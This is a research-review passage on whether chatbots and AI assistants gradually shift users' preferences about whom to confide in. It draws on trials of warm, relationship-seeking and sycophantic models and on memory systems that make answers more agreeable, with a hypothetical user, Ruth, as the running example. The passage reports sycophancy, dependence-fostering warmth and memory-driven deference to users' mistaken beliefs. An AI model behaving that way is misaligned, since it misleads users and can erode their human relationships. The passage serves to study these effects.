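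Random assignment deals with selection because chance decides who talks to a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with a control activity. However, people who wanted more social contact were more inclined to see the chatbot as human, and those who did reported larger effects on their social lives. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment, in which university students talked to a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen student, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. By contrast, Hedrih (2025) reports in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* that severely lonely Chinese students were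 less lonely after one, three and five months of using Replika.

Selection lowers the estimate of the weekly push, because some of the drift that researchers might credit to the assistant would have happened anyway. By itself, it implies nothing about retention or feedback. Even so, a prior inclination and later influence can work together. A break-up may explain why someone starts talking to a companion, but not why they still prefer it two years later, when the grief has passed. If people who badly want contact respond most, an average over everyone will understate the effect on them.

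### Older media may be a poor guide

Sceptics can also point to history. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people's existing attitudes and limited attention have long made it hard to make lasting changes to public opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either obstacle. Even the shift of two or three points among American voters was larger than the average effect of political advertising.

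Social media feeds seem to be the closest precedent, since they also adapt to each person and hold their attention for years. If months of exposure to a feed changed people's attitudes only slightly, that would suggest that retention is low or the loops are weak, and an assistant might do no more. But a feed mostly selects posts that other people wrote, and these often contradict one another. It can't answer a doubt Ruth has just raised, and it has to infer from her clicks what she would tell an assistant directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation with an AI system was more persuasive than a fixed message written by one.

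Political attitudes may also be the wrong comparison. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that feeds tuned for clicks can encourage addictive use, so a feed might change how someone wants to spend an evening without changing their opinions. Ruth's preference about where to take her troubles is more like a preference about how to spend an evening than an opinion about a policy.

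## What trials lasting weeks have measured

Ruth's wish to take her troubles to an assistant is a preference about whom to confide in. Researchers have begun to track preferences like hers in people who talk to an AI system several times a week. In longitudinal trials, they randomly assign people to conditions and question them repeatedly over several weeks. The effect should grow from week to week if influence compounds, or appear mostly early and then stay about the same if influence levels off.

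Three of these trials were large, and in each of them people said whether they would turn to an AI system in future.

### A month of daily ChatGPT use

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, describe a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. OpenAI collaborated on the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person a type of conversation. One group received a new personal topic every day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another received non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The rest talked about anything they liked.

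On day 1 and day 28, people said whom they would choose for seven activities, including venting or talking about personal issues. Their options were a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face or no preference, and they could pick more than one. For personal issues, the share who picked a chatbot rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent over the month, while the share who picked a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. Nearly all the change came from people who had been free to talk about themselves.

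| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI, day 1 → day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) published earlier results from the same trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain some changes over the month. Comparing the other groups with the people who discussed non-personal topics partly solves this problem. If the time of year affected everyone equally, subtracting that group's change leaves the effect of talking about personal things. For choosing AI, the effect is 12.8 percentage points in the personal group and 10.7 in the group that talked about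 anything. For choosing a human, it is −8.8 and −3.9 points, and only the −8.8 was statistically significant. This is still not a comparison with life without an assistant, because chatting about a non-personal topic such as history could also have changed how people felt about confiding in an assistant.

On day 1, before the trial could have affected anyone, 31.6 per cent of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with only 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, random assignment would produce a gap this large much less than once in a hundred trials. One possible reason is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were counted. The rest withdrew, skipped surveys or daily tasks, or used the chatbot too little. People who stuck with a month of personal prompts may have been more open to confiding in AI than people who stuck with a month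 of prompts about history and science. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences in their statistical tests, which helps, but people who stay can differ in other ways.

In the same trial, a language model classed 43.1 per cent of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, compared with 9.6 per cent in the group that could talk about anything. Yet that group's preference for AI shifted about five-sixths as far as the personal group's. So the first few personal conversations may cause most of the shift. But this is uncertain because the groups started with different preferences, and general chat could have had an effect of its own.

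Shi and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after adjusting for their topic and starting preference. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with roughly twice the odds of choosing AI. However, the researchers didn't assign the amount of validation, and people who were already warming to the chatbot may have told it more and so received more validation.

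### What five minutes can do

Shi and colleagues also found a shift after a single conversation. In two laboratory experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI system or another participant. Regardless of their choice, the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes of text chat. One experiment used ChatGPT and the other used Claude. Among the 944 people who shared an experience, 70.1 per cent of those who talked to AI said they would choose AI the next time they had a significant emotional experience, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who talked to a person.

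This gap of nearly 25 points is much larger than the change over a month of daily use, but the questions were different. The human alternative in the laboratory was a stranger, while people in the month-long trial could have been thinking of a friend or a therapist.

The gap is also weaker evidence about AI than it appears, because most of it seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. Based on the group sizes, about 68 per cent of those who talked to AI had wanted to beforehand, and that share hardly changed. Among those who talked to a person, the share who wanted AI fell from about 62 per cent to 45.5 per cent. These changes are approximate because the wording changed slightly between the two questions, from "another participant" to "a human stranger". People who talked to a stranger also rated their partner as much less judgmental than they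 had expected.

After talking to AI, some people who had wanted a human rated its emotional support as highly as people who had preferred AI from the start had expected to. Shi and colleagues call the choice of a confidant "path-dependent", meaning that using one source of support makes people more likely to choose it again. After an evening with the assistant, Ruth might be more likely to turn to it again, and the same could be true of an evening with a friend.

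### Liking and wanting

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, they found slightly less dependence in the group assigned personal topics than in the group that could talk about anything. But the share of people who would take personal issues to AI rose most in the group assigned personal topics.

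Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can barely enjoy a cigarette and still crave the next one. Ruth's preference is closer to wanting, so she may keep choosing the assistant even if she comes to enjoy it less.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured both liking and wanting over four weeks. They studied what happens when an AI system is relationship-seeking, meaning it invites a bond by joking, claiming feelings, disclosing things about itself and seeming to care about the user.

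Kirk and colleagues needed to set the strength of this behaviour precisely. They changed the model's internal calculations rather than giving it an instruction such as "be warm", because users can talk a model out of following an instruction. As a language model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. The researchers collected thousands of example conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one, and used them to train a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they could add to the activations at one layer. Adding the vector makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. Multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number changes the strength of the effect.

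They used five settings, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In simulated chats where a user asked the AI to change its manner halfway through, models with written instructions changed by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model changed by less than 0.25. A separate group of 297 people confirmed that the AI seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the setting increased, and hardly less coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 37 to 89 per cent over a slightly wider range of settings. Some of the effects of warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

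In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy, and to use an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

After each conversation, people rated how engaging the AI was from 0 to 100. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session and 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding versions. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed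 between the versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train models on ratings from single conversations will overestimate how much people keep liking a warm manner.

One measure of wanting was what the researchers call separation distress, or how strongly people agreed at the end of each week that they were sad their conversations with the AI had finished for the week. It was 6 points higher on average for the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warmer ones. Over the same period, people's ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

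The rise in separation distress is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. By then, "finished this week" in the question meant finished for good. The end of the trial also ended their paid work, which may have made some people sad whichever AI they had. These effects can't explain why warmer versions produced more distress throughout, but they make the increase over time hard to trust.

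People who had used a relationship-seeking version of the AI scored 5.83 points higher out of 100 than people who had used a relationship-avoiding version when asked whether they would seek AI companionship in future. Emotional conversations raised the score by 7.50 points compared with political ones. In the single-session study, these differences were 1.29 and 2.70 points, and neither was statistically significant.

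The comparison shows that one session left no detectable effect a month later, but it can't show whether the effect needs repetition or how much each extra session added. People with a single session answered the question a month after it, while people in the longer trial answered straight after their last conversation, so one conversation might have caused a shift that faded before anyone measured it. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the studies.

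Kirk and colleagues also checked whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals by estimating whether each person's ratings of the AI and their separation distress rose or fell over the month.

| Direction over four weeks | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking fell and wanting rose | 23.0% |
| Both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose and wanting fell | 13.8% |

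The researchers regard falling liking with rising wanting as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will follow this pattern. The figure is one in 11 if the relationship-seeking version also discusses emotional topics and the relationship-avoiding one discusses politics. But the categories record only the direction of change, so someone whose wanting rose very slightly counts the same as someone who became strongly attached. The rise in the final week will also have put more people in the "wanting rose" groups.

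Most of these effects were strongest at a setting of 0.5. At the highest setting, people seemed to find the AI's displays of feeling excessive. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, partway to the most effective setting.

### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

The third large trial compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,364 Americans randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group talked to the sycophantic AI, which affirmed their views, one to the neutral AI, and one to an AI that challenged them. The fourth talked to no AI and filled in surveys only at the beginning and end.

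Participants who used an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, and all three versions of the AI ran on GPT-4o. The researchers made the neutral version by having the model write an ordinary answer and removing any validating language in a second pass. They chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. None of the versions had memory.

Every week, people rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. The sycophantic AI's ratings came 0.37 points closer to those of friends and family than the neutral AI's did, on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Statistical analysis linked it mainly to feeling understood by the AI. People did not become more certain of their views, which could also have explained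 the difference.

People with the sycophantic AI also rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions lower than people with the neutral AI did, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This difference between the groups does not show that anyone's satisfaction fell over the three weeks. The groups did not differ in how much time they said they spent with others.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the gap in satisfaction arose because people compared the AI with the humans in their lives. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points, and this smaller advantage accounted for about 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction. The sycophantic AI had no significant effect on how well people felt other humans understood them. So Ruth's friends could listen as well as before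 and still seem less satisfying, because the assistant made her feel almost as well understood as they did.

Another explanation is that an agreeable AI encourages people to blame their friends and partners for conflicts. The researchers tested this on 1,099 other people and found no sign of it after one conversation. In a further experiment, one conversation with the sycophantic AI made people expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked the matter through.

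The trial's main weakness for measuring growth is that it has no comparable baseline. The survey before the trial asked about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the person's assigned AI, so the researchers treated the two as different measures. The first comparable measurement came after a week of conversations, so the effect might have appeared in the first ten minutes or grown over several days.

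### Steps, slopes and declines

An effect can appear within days and then hold steady, or it can keep growing or shrink. The trials have found all three patterns, depending on what the researchers asked. If influence compounds, as some people expect, the effect should grow faster over time.

| What people reported | Trial | What happened over time | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take personal issues to AI | Shi and colleagues | 25.4% on day 1, 31.9% on day 28 | Unknown |
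| Inclination to seek advice from AI, compared with friends and family | Ibrahim and colleagues | Higher with sycophantic than with neutral AI, by a similar amount throughout | Step |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | Kirk and colleagues | 14.5 points higher with warmer versions, with no clear change after week 1 | Step |
| Feeling understood by the AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | Rose over three weeks, fastest with sycophantic AI | Slope |
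| Relying on the AI | Kirk and colleagues | Gap between emotional and political topics grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points | Slope |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | Kirk and colleagues | Rose 1.9 points a week, mostly in the last week | Slope or late jump |
| How engaging the AI is | Kirk and colleagues | Gap between warmer and colder versions shrank from 11 to 4 points | Decline |

The measure closest to Ruth's preference was where people would go for advice, and it seems to have jumped in the first week and then held steady. Suppose that, in the formula for weekly shifts, retention and feedback together come to 0.9, so a tenth of any shift disappears each week. An effect of 0.19 standard deviations then needs a weekly push of only 0.019 to hold steady, so the first week's conversations would have pushed people about ten times as hard as each later week's. But there may have been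 no build-up at all. People may have been reporting how much they liked the adviser they were using, and the effect might have disappeared as soon as they stopped using it.

The growing gap in reliance is better evidence for people who expect compounding. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to talk to the AI between sessions and had acted on its advice. People who discussed emotional topics also became more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than people who discussed politics, and that gap grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points. The same loop could affect Ruth, leading her to tell the assistant more as she gets used to it. But the researchers fitted straight lines to four weekly measurements, so their analysis can detect growth but can't show whether it was speeding up.

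Two of the trials also had conflicting results. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt better understood by the AI as the weeks passed, while Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood. The trials used different models and asked the question differently. Everyone in the American trial discussed a personal dilemma, while half the people in the British trial argued about policy. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and until someone finds out which, we can't rely on either result to predict what a typical user would feel.

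A smaller study that ran slightly longer found no clear growth. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, a different team from the one that simulated delusional spirals, followed 149 people for five weeks in 2024 and surveyed them six times. They asked 89 people to use an assistant for emotional or social purposes for at least ten minutes a day, and the other 60 to carry on as usual.

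On average, feelings of attachment to AI rose by 61 per cent from their starting level in the active group and by 28 per cent in the usual-use group, a difference of 33 percentage points with a margin of error from 2 to 64. Part of the active group's rise might have happened anyway, since attachment also seemed to increase among people who hadn't changed their habits, although that increase was not statistically significant. The researchers found no significant sign that the difference between the groups grew with time, but with so few people they could easily have missed a modest trend.

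### What four weeks leave out

Shi and colleagues measured preferences only on day 1 and day 28, so their trial can't show how the rise of 6.5 points was spread over the four weeks. It might all have come on the first day, evenly at about a quarter of a point per day, or mostly in the last week. If it was a single step on the first day, 31.9 per cent would still choose AI after a year. If it continued at 6.5 points every four weeks, the figure would pass 100 per cent within the year, so even a steady rise would have to slow down at some point, and the trial doesn't show when.

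Measuring every week helps, but four weeks is a short time to see compounding. In the earlier worked example, feedback had added only about 0.014 standard deviations to Ruth's shift after four weeks. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison would need roughly 80,000 people in each group to detect a difference that small reliably. The American trial had about 340 per group, and a trial of that size could detect compounding within a month only if the compounding were much faster than in the example.

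Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reported. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people who said they would take personal issues to a chatbot went on to do so. Kirk and colleagues did test behaviour once. At the end of the trial, they told people that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to their AI, which took time and earned no extra pay. About 44 per cent did. People who had used the AI for a month had twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had one session, but again, people were not randomly assigned between the studies. Saying goodbye can also be simple politeness, and people often said it to the coldest version too.

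All three large trials took their last measurements at or near the last day of use, so they can't show how much of a preference formed over weeks of conversation lasts after use ends. The persuasion studies followed people for months, but after only one or two conversations.

In two of the trials, the researchers also decided how often people talked to the AI. Kirk and colleagues allowed one scheduled conversation each weekday, and Ibrahim and colleagues allowed 12 in all. That makes the groups easy to compare, but it prevents the loop in which Ruth opens the app more often because she has come to prefer it. In the ChatGPT trial, by Fang and colleagues, people had to talk for at least five minutes a day but could talk for longer. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with little change over the four weeks, although one person averaged nearly 28.

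People who expect effects to level off can fairly cite this result, since a self-reinforcing preference should have raised the average. But the participants were completing a daily task for a study, and many were discussing a topic someone else had picked, whereas Ruth opens her assistant when something has gone wrong and her friends are asleep.

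## Does memory add to the effect?

If influence compounds, the notes that Ruth's assistant keeps on her are an obvious reason why. The notes would have to change what the assistant writes, and the changed answers would then have to change what Ruth wants. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately, and have found much clearer effects on answers than on people.

### A trial with and without memory

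In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned whether the AI had memory. Of the people who began the conversations, 999 used an AI with memory and 997 used one that started fresh each day. For the memory group, GPT-4o summarised every conversation, noting facts about the person, their preferences and emotions, the advice the AI had given and anything it had claimed about itself. It then combined the daily summaries into weekly ones. From the second day, the AI received these summaries and an instruction to use them.

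When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, the memory group gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the other group. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI, or on their emotional and social health at the end of the month. The researchers describe memory's effects as mostly null, with exceptions that included small shifts towards seeing the AI as a friend and towards thinking that AI assistants seem conscious.

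| What people rated from 0 to 100 | Effect of memory | Effect of a warmer manner |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +2.98 | +14.48 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +4.53 | +11.01 |
| How engaging the AI is | None detected | +7.40 |
| How likeable the AI is | None detected | +5.44 |

The last column compares relationship-seeking versions with relationship-avoiding ones, which the researchers deliberately made cold, so it shows a larger contrast than a user would find between two ordinary products. Even so, the AI's manner mattered much more than its memory.

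This is good evidence that memory has no large effect in the first month, but weak evidence about a slow loop like the one in the earlier worked example, which adds almost nothing in four weeks. With about 1,000 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect a difference of about 0.125 standard deviations.

The conversations may also have contained little that was useful to remember, since they were short and half the participants discussed UK policy. Remembering someone's views on a tax is less useful than remembering their quarrel with a sister.

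### Feeling remembered by an AI that forgets

Some people felt that an AI knew them even though it had stored nothing about them. Among participants whose AI had no memory, those who used a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those who used a relationship-avoiding one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a warm manner creates an illusion of personalisation, and that this may explain why memory added so little.

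The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues points the same way. The software wiped the chat history after every conversation, yet people who used the sycophantic or the neutral AI felt slightly better understood as the weeks went on. Their other ratings after each session, such as mood and how certain they were of their views, stayed flat or fell slightly, so they weren't just giving higher marks to everything.

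One explanation is that users remember earlier conversations even if the assistant doesn't. Ruth may learn which details to include and how to phrase a problem to get a useful reply, and then feel better understood by a system that hasn't changed. If so, some of the build-up that people attribute to the assistant's memory would happen without it. But all the versions in this trial lacked memory, so we can't tell whether memory would have made the rise steeper.

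### Does feeling remembered lead people to say more?

Ruth might also tell the assistant more because it remembers her, which would give it more to remember. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) looked for this loop in 24 university students. Each student had ten daily voice conversations of about five minutes with an agent called InteLLA, which ran on GPT-4o-mini. At every turn, the software searched earlier conversations for relevant passages, and each session after the first opened with a reference to the previous one.

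After every session, the students rated the agent and the conversation on seven-point scales. Their ratings of how willing they felt to discuss a wide range of topics and personal matters rose by 0.08 points per session, or roughly 0.7 over the ten sessions. Their ratings of how well the agent remembered and understood them didn't rise.

But when a student felt better remembered than usual in one session, they tended to be more comfortable disclosing things in the next. A one-point increase in feeling remembered predicted a 0.165-point increase in comfort, after accounting for how comfortable the student had been before. A one-point increase in comfort predicted a 0.268-point increase in feeling remembered in the next session, though this link was not statistically significant in a stricter check. If both links are real, one extra point of feeling remembered would lead to roughly 0.04 extra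 points two sessions later (0.165 × 0.268), which is too little for the effect to build on itself.

Feeling remembered also depended on more than the software. Students who had enjoyed a session, or had felt familiar with the agent, rated its memory higher the next time. Forgetting could also set the relationship back. One student said that after InteLLA forgot their cat's name, they began treating it as speaking practice and stopped trying to build a relationship with it.

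All 24 students used the agent with memory, so Sumida and colleagues can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of ten days of conversation. They also measured how comfortable people felt disclosing things, and a person can feel comfortable but still disclose little.

### What stored notes do to the answers

There is stronger evidence that memory changes how the assistant responds. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 students at American universities, who replaced their usual chatbot with one running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent it an average of 90 messages each, on topics including coursework, health and travel.

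The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all ten posters were in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the posts as questions a student might ask and put them to five models. The models received the question alone, with two weeks of a student's conversation, or with a short profile that a language model had written from that conversation. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5 per cent of the time.

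| Model | Sycophantic answers with the question alone | Change with the full conversation | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. This matters because commercial assistants increasingly work from profiles. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction contributed more to the effect than the information in the profile. The size of the effect didn't depend on how accurately the model had inferred the student's personality.

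Some models became more agreeable even when the researchers added chatbot conversations that had nothing to do with the student. Agreeableness rose 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that Jain suggested the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

Content did matter when the models explained political topics. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding their conversations made no difference on average, but the match was a quarter to half a point closer when the model could infer a student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing. A longer record might therefore produce more mirroring, as the researchers expect, because it gives a model more to infer from. But they could examine two weeks at most,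 and they had to build their own profiles because companies don't let outsiders test the memory in their products directly.

### How a note can lose the correction

A profile omits parts of the conversation behind it, and those omissions can matter. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user holds a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a moral view that most people would reject. They fed each conversation to one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which extract short notes and supply them to a model later. They then asked the model a question on the same subject and counted how often it adopted the user's mistake when it had answered correctly without any context.

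OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7 per cent of the moral questions when given the whole conversation, and on 18 to 41 per cent when given notes from the memory systems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6 per cent to 40.2 per cent with notes from Mem0. The rise was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.1 per cent to at most 3.7 per cent.

Bensal and colleagues blame mainly the step that extracts the notes. The systems tend to save what the user said and discard the assistant's reply, so a correction disappears and the mistake remains. To test this, the researchers had the simulated assistant argue against the user's view. This barely changed Mem0's result on moral questions (42.1 per cent, compared with 43.7 when the assistant was supportive). It helped more with Zep, which seems to keep some of the assistant's side. When the simulated user admitted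 the mistake, the figure for Mem0 fell to 6.9 per cent.

Something similar could have happened to Ruth in March. Even if the assistant had replied that her friends would probably want to hear about the quarrel, a system like this might have saved only that she prefers not to discuss family problems with friends. Unless she had taken the remark back herself, the assistant would have had no record in later conversations that she had heard a reason to reconsider.

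Notes can also help. When the simulated user's belief was correct, the notes led models that had first answered wrongly to the right answer on 72 to 87 per cent of moral questions. The systems pass on the user's view, whether it is right or wrong. When the researchers changed one memory system to include the assistant's replies or a summary of the conversation, sycophancy fell substantially and the system recalled facts as well as before.

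These conversations were synthetic and had at most four turns on each side, though human raters found most of them at least partly realistic. The questions in them also had accepted answers, unlike the question of whether Ruth should ring a friend on a Saturday, so we don't know how much her notes would influence the reply she gets.

### One remark, many answers

Sycophancy ordinarily depends on the user voicing an opinion in the conversation, but an assistant with memory can also defer to opinions it has stored. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for when assistants should ignore stored memories, defines memory-induced sycophancy as deferring to a user's stored beliefs or traits on a question where they should not affect the answer.

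Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, asked models factual questions with and without a misleading memory. For example, they asked whether the Great Wall can be seen from space, either alone or with a natural-sounding memory that the user had learned at school that it can. The memory lowered accuracy in all three models they tested. The largest change was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose accuracy fell from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent, while the share of its answers that followed the misleading cue rose from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent.

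Xiang and colleagues point out that one memory can affect answers in many later sessions, which is the best argument that memory helps influence accumulate. If the assistant remembers what Ruth said about her friends in March, her remark can tilt the advice she gets in April, May and June instead of affecting only one conversation. Each tilted answer is another small push, so the weekly push could continue even if she never mentioned her friends again.

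The same persistence could also keep a preference from changing. Suppose Ruth makes up with her sister in August and wants to see people more. An assistant that works from the March note would keep suggesting quiet weekends alone, which would pull her back towards what she wanted when she was unhappier. Xiang and colleagues test, among other things, whether an assistant drops a preference that the user has since changed, and find that current memory systems often make poor use of what they retrieve.

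After OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, it acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that memory can make the effects of sycophancy worse "in some cases", but added that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". OpenAI published no figures with this statement, which fits the results of Jain and colleagues, in which profiles made three of the five models more agreeable and left two unchanged.

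### From the answers to the person

If memory makes assistants more agreeable, and agreeable assistants change people, memory should change people too. Ibrahim and colleagues found evidence for the second step: a shift of 0.19 standard deviations towards taking advice from a sycophantic AI. No trial described here has tested both steps together, using a profile known to make the answers more agreeable.

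As a rough estimate, suppose a neutral assistant never affirms the user, a sycophantic one always does, and memory moves an assistant a third of the way from one to the other, about the rise Jain and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4. If the effect on people is proportional to that shift, memory would increase their preference for the assistant's advice by about 0.06 standard deviations. That is half the smallest effect the trial by Kirk and colleagues could reliably detect, so the large effects on answers are consistent with the mostly null effects on people.

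Memory may also have changed the answers less in that trial, which ran on Llama 3.1. Llama 4 Scout, the only Llama model that Jain and colleagues tested, did not become more agreeable when it received a profile. But it is a different model from Llama 3.1, so this is only weak evidence.

Memory might also add to the effect by making answers better, so that people come back more often. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) casts some doubt on this. Its 87 participants drew up profiles from their own ChatGPT histories, then compared answers that did and didn't use their memories, in response to questions they had asked. When the model was told to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the answer with memory 38.7 per cent of the time and the one without it 41.9 per cent, and otherwise had no preference. When the model was encouraged to use memories wherever it could, they preferred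 the answer with memory 34.6 per cent of the time and the one without it 49.3 per cent.

The researchers picked the pairs in which memory made the most difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use, where memory may often change nothing. They also told participants to leave out sensitive information, which would include much of what Ruth's assistant knows about her. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that remembering more automatically makes an assistant more attractive. Automatic judges, which developers often use in place of people, chose the answers with memory substantially more often than the participants did. A developer who relied on them could end up with an assistant that uses its memories more than people want.

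Memory would make influence compound only if a growing record made each week's effect larger. The experiments on answers give little sign of this so far. Of the memory systems Bensal and colleagues tested, Mem0 supplied the least text, an average of 1.3 short notes per moral question, but still produced the most sycophancy in GPT-5.2. If a single note can produce most of the effect, adding hundreds more may not strengthen it on that subject. A longer record would cover more subjects, though, so it could tilt answers about Ruth's job, health and weekends as well as those about her sister.

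None of these studies tested a profile built over many months. The longest record in the trials covered four weeks of short conversations, at most about three and a half hours in total. After a year, Ruth's profile might fit her far better, or it might be full of outdated notes that make her trust it less.

The trials also did not include an assistant that acts on what it remembers. In all of them, the AI only talked. Ruth's assistant might soon see a free Saturday in her calendar and book a walk for one because its notes about her suggest she likes to be alone when she is upset. She could accept the plan without considering whether she would rather see a friend.

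## Would users notice that their preferences had changed?

If Ruth accepts the solitary walk, she may well think she has always liked to be alone when she is upset. To see that this is new, she would need to know what she wanted in January. She probably never wrote that down, so she would have to rely on her memory, which is a poor guide to past preferences.

### Rebuilding the past from the present

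According to a theory psychologists have used since 1989, people work out what they used to think from what they think now. They ask whether anything has happened that would have changed their view, and if nothing comes to mind, they conclude that they have always felt this way.

By December, Ruth would rather take most of her troubles to the assistant than to a friend. If she looks for when this began, she finds only a few hundred short chats, none of which felt important. She would probably remember her January self as more like her present self than she really was. If two of her friends moved abroad that summer, she may blame the move for the whole change. But her preference changed for five troubles in ten, and the move accounted for only two of those five.

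People can also remember more change than occurred. SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, notes that many people wrongly believe the quality of their lives has changed. They may be relying on general ideas about how people develop. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but expected no further change, which matches research findings about people in general. Ruth has no such general idea to rely on, because hardly anyone knows how a year with an assistant usually affects a person.

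### Defending choices they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the researchers handed over a photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. Sometimes they had secretly swapped the two photographs, so people received the face they had rejected. People often failed to notice and gave reasons for preferring it, an effect called choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but were afraid to say so.

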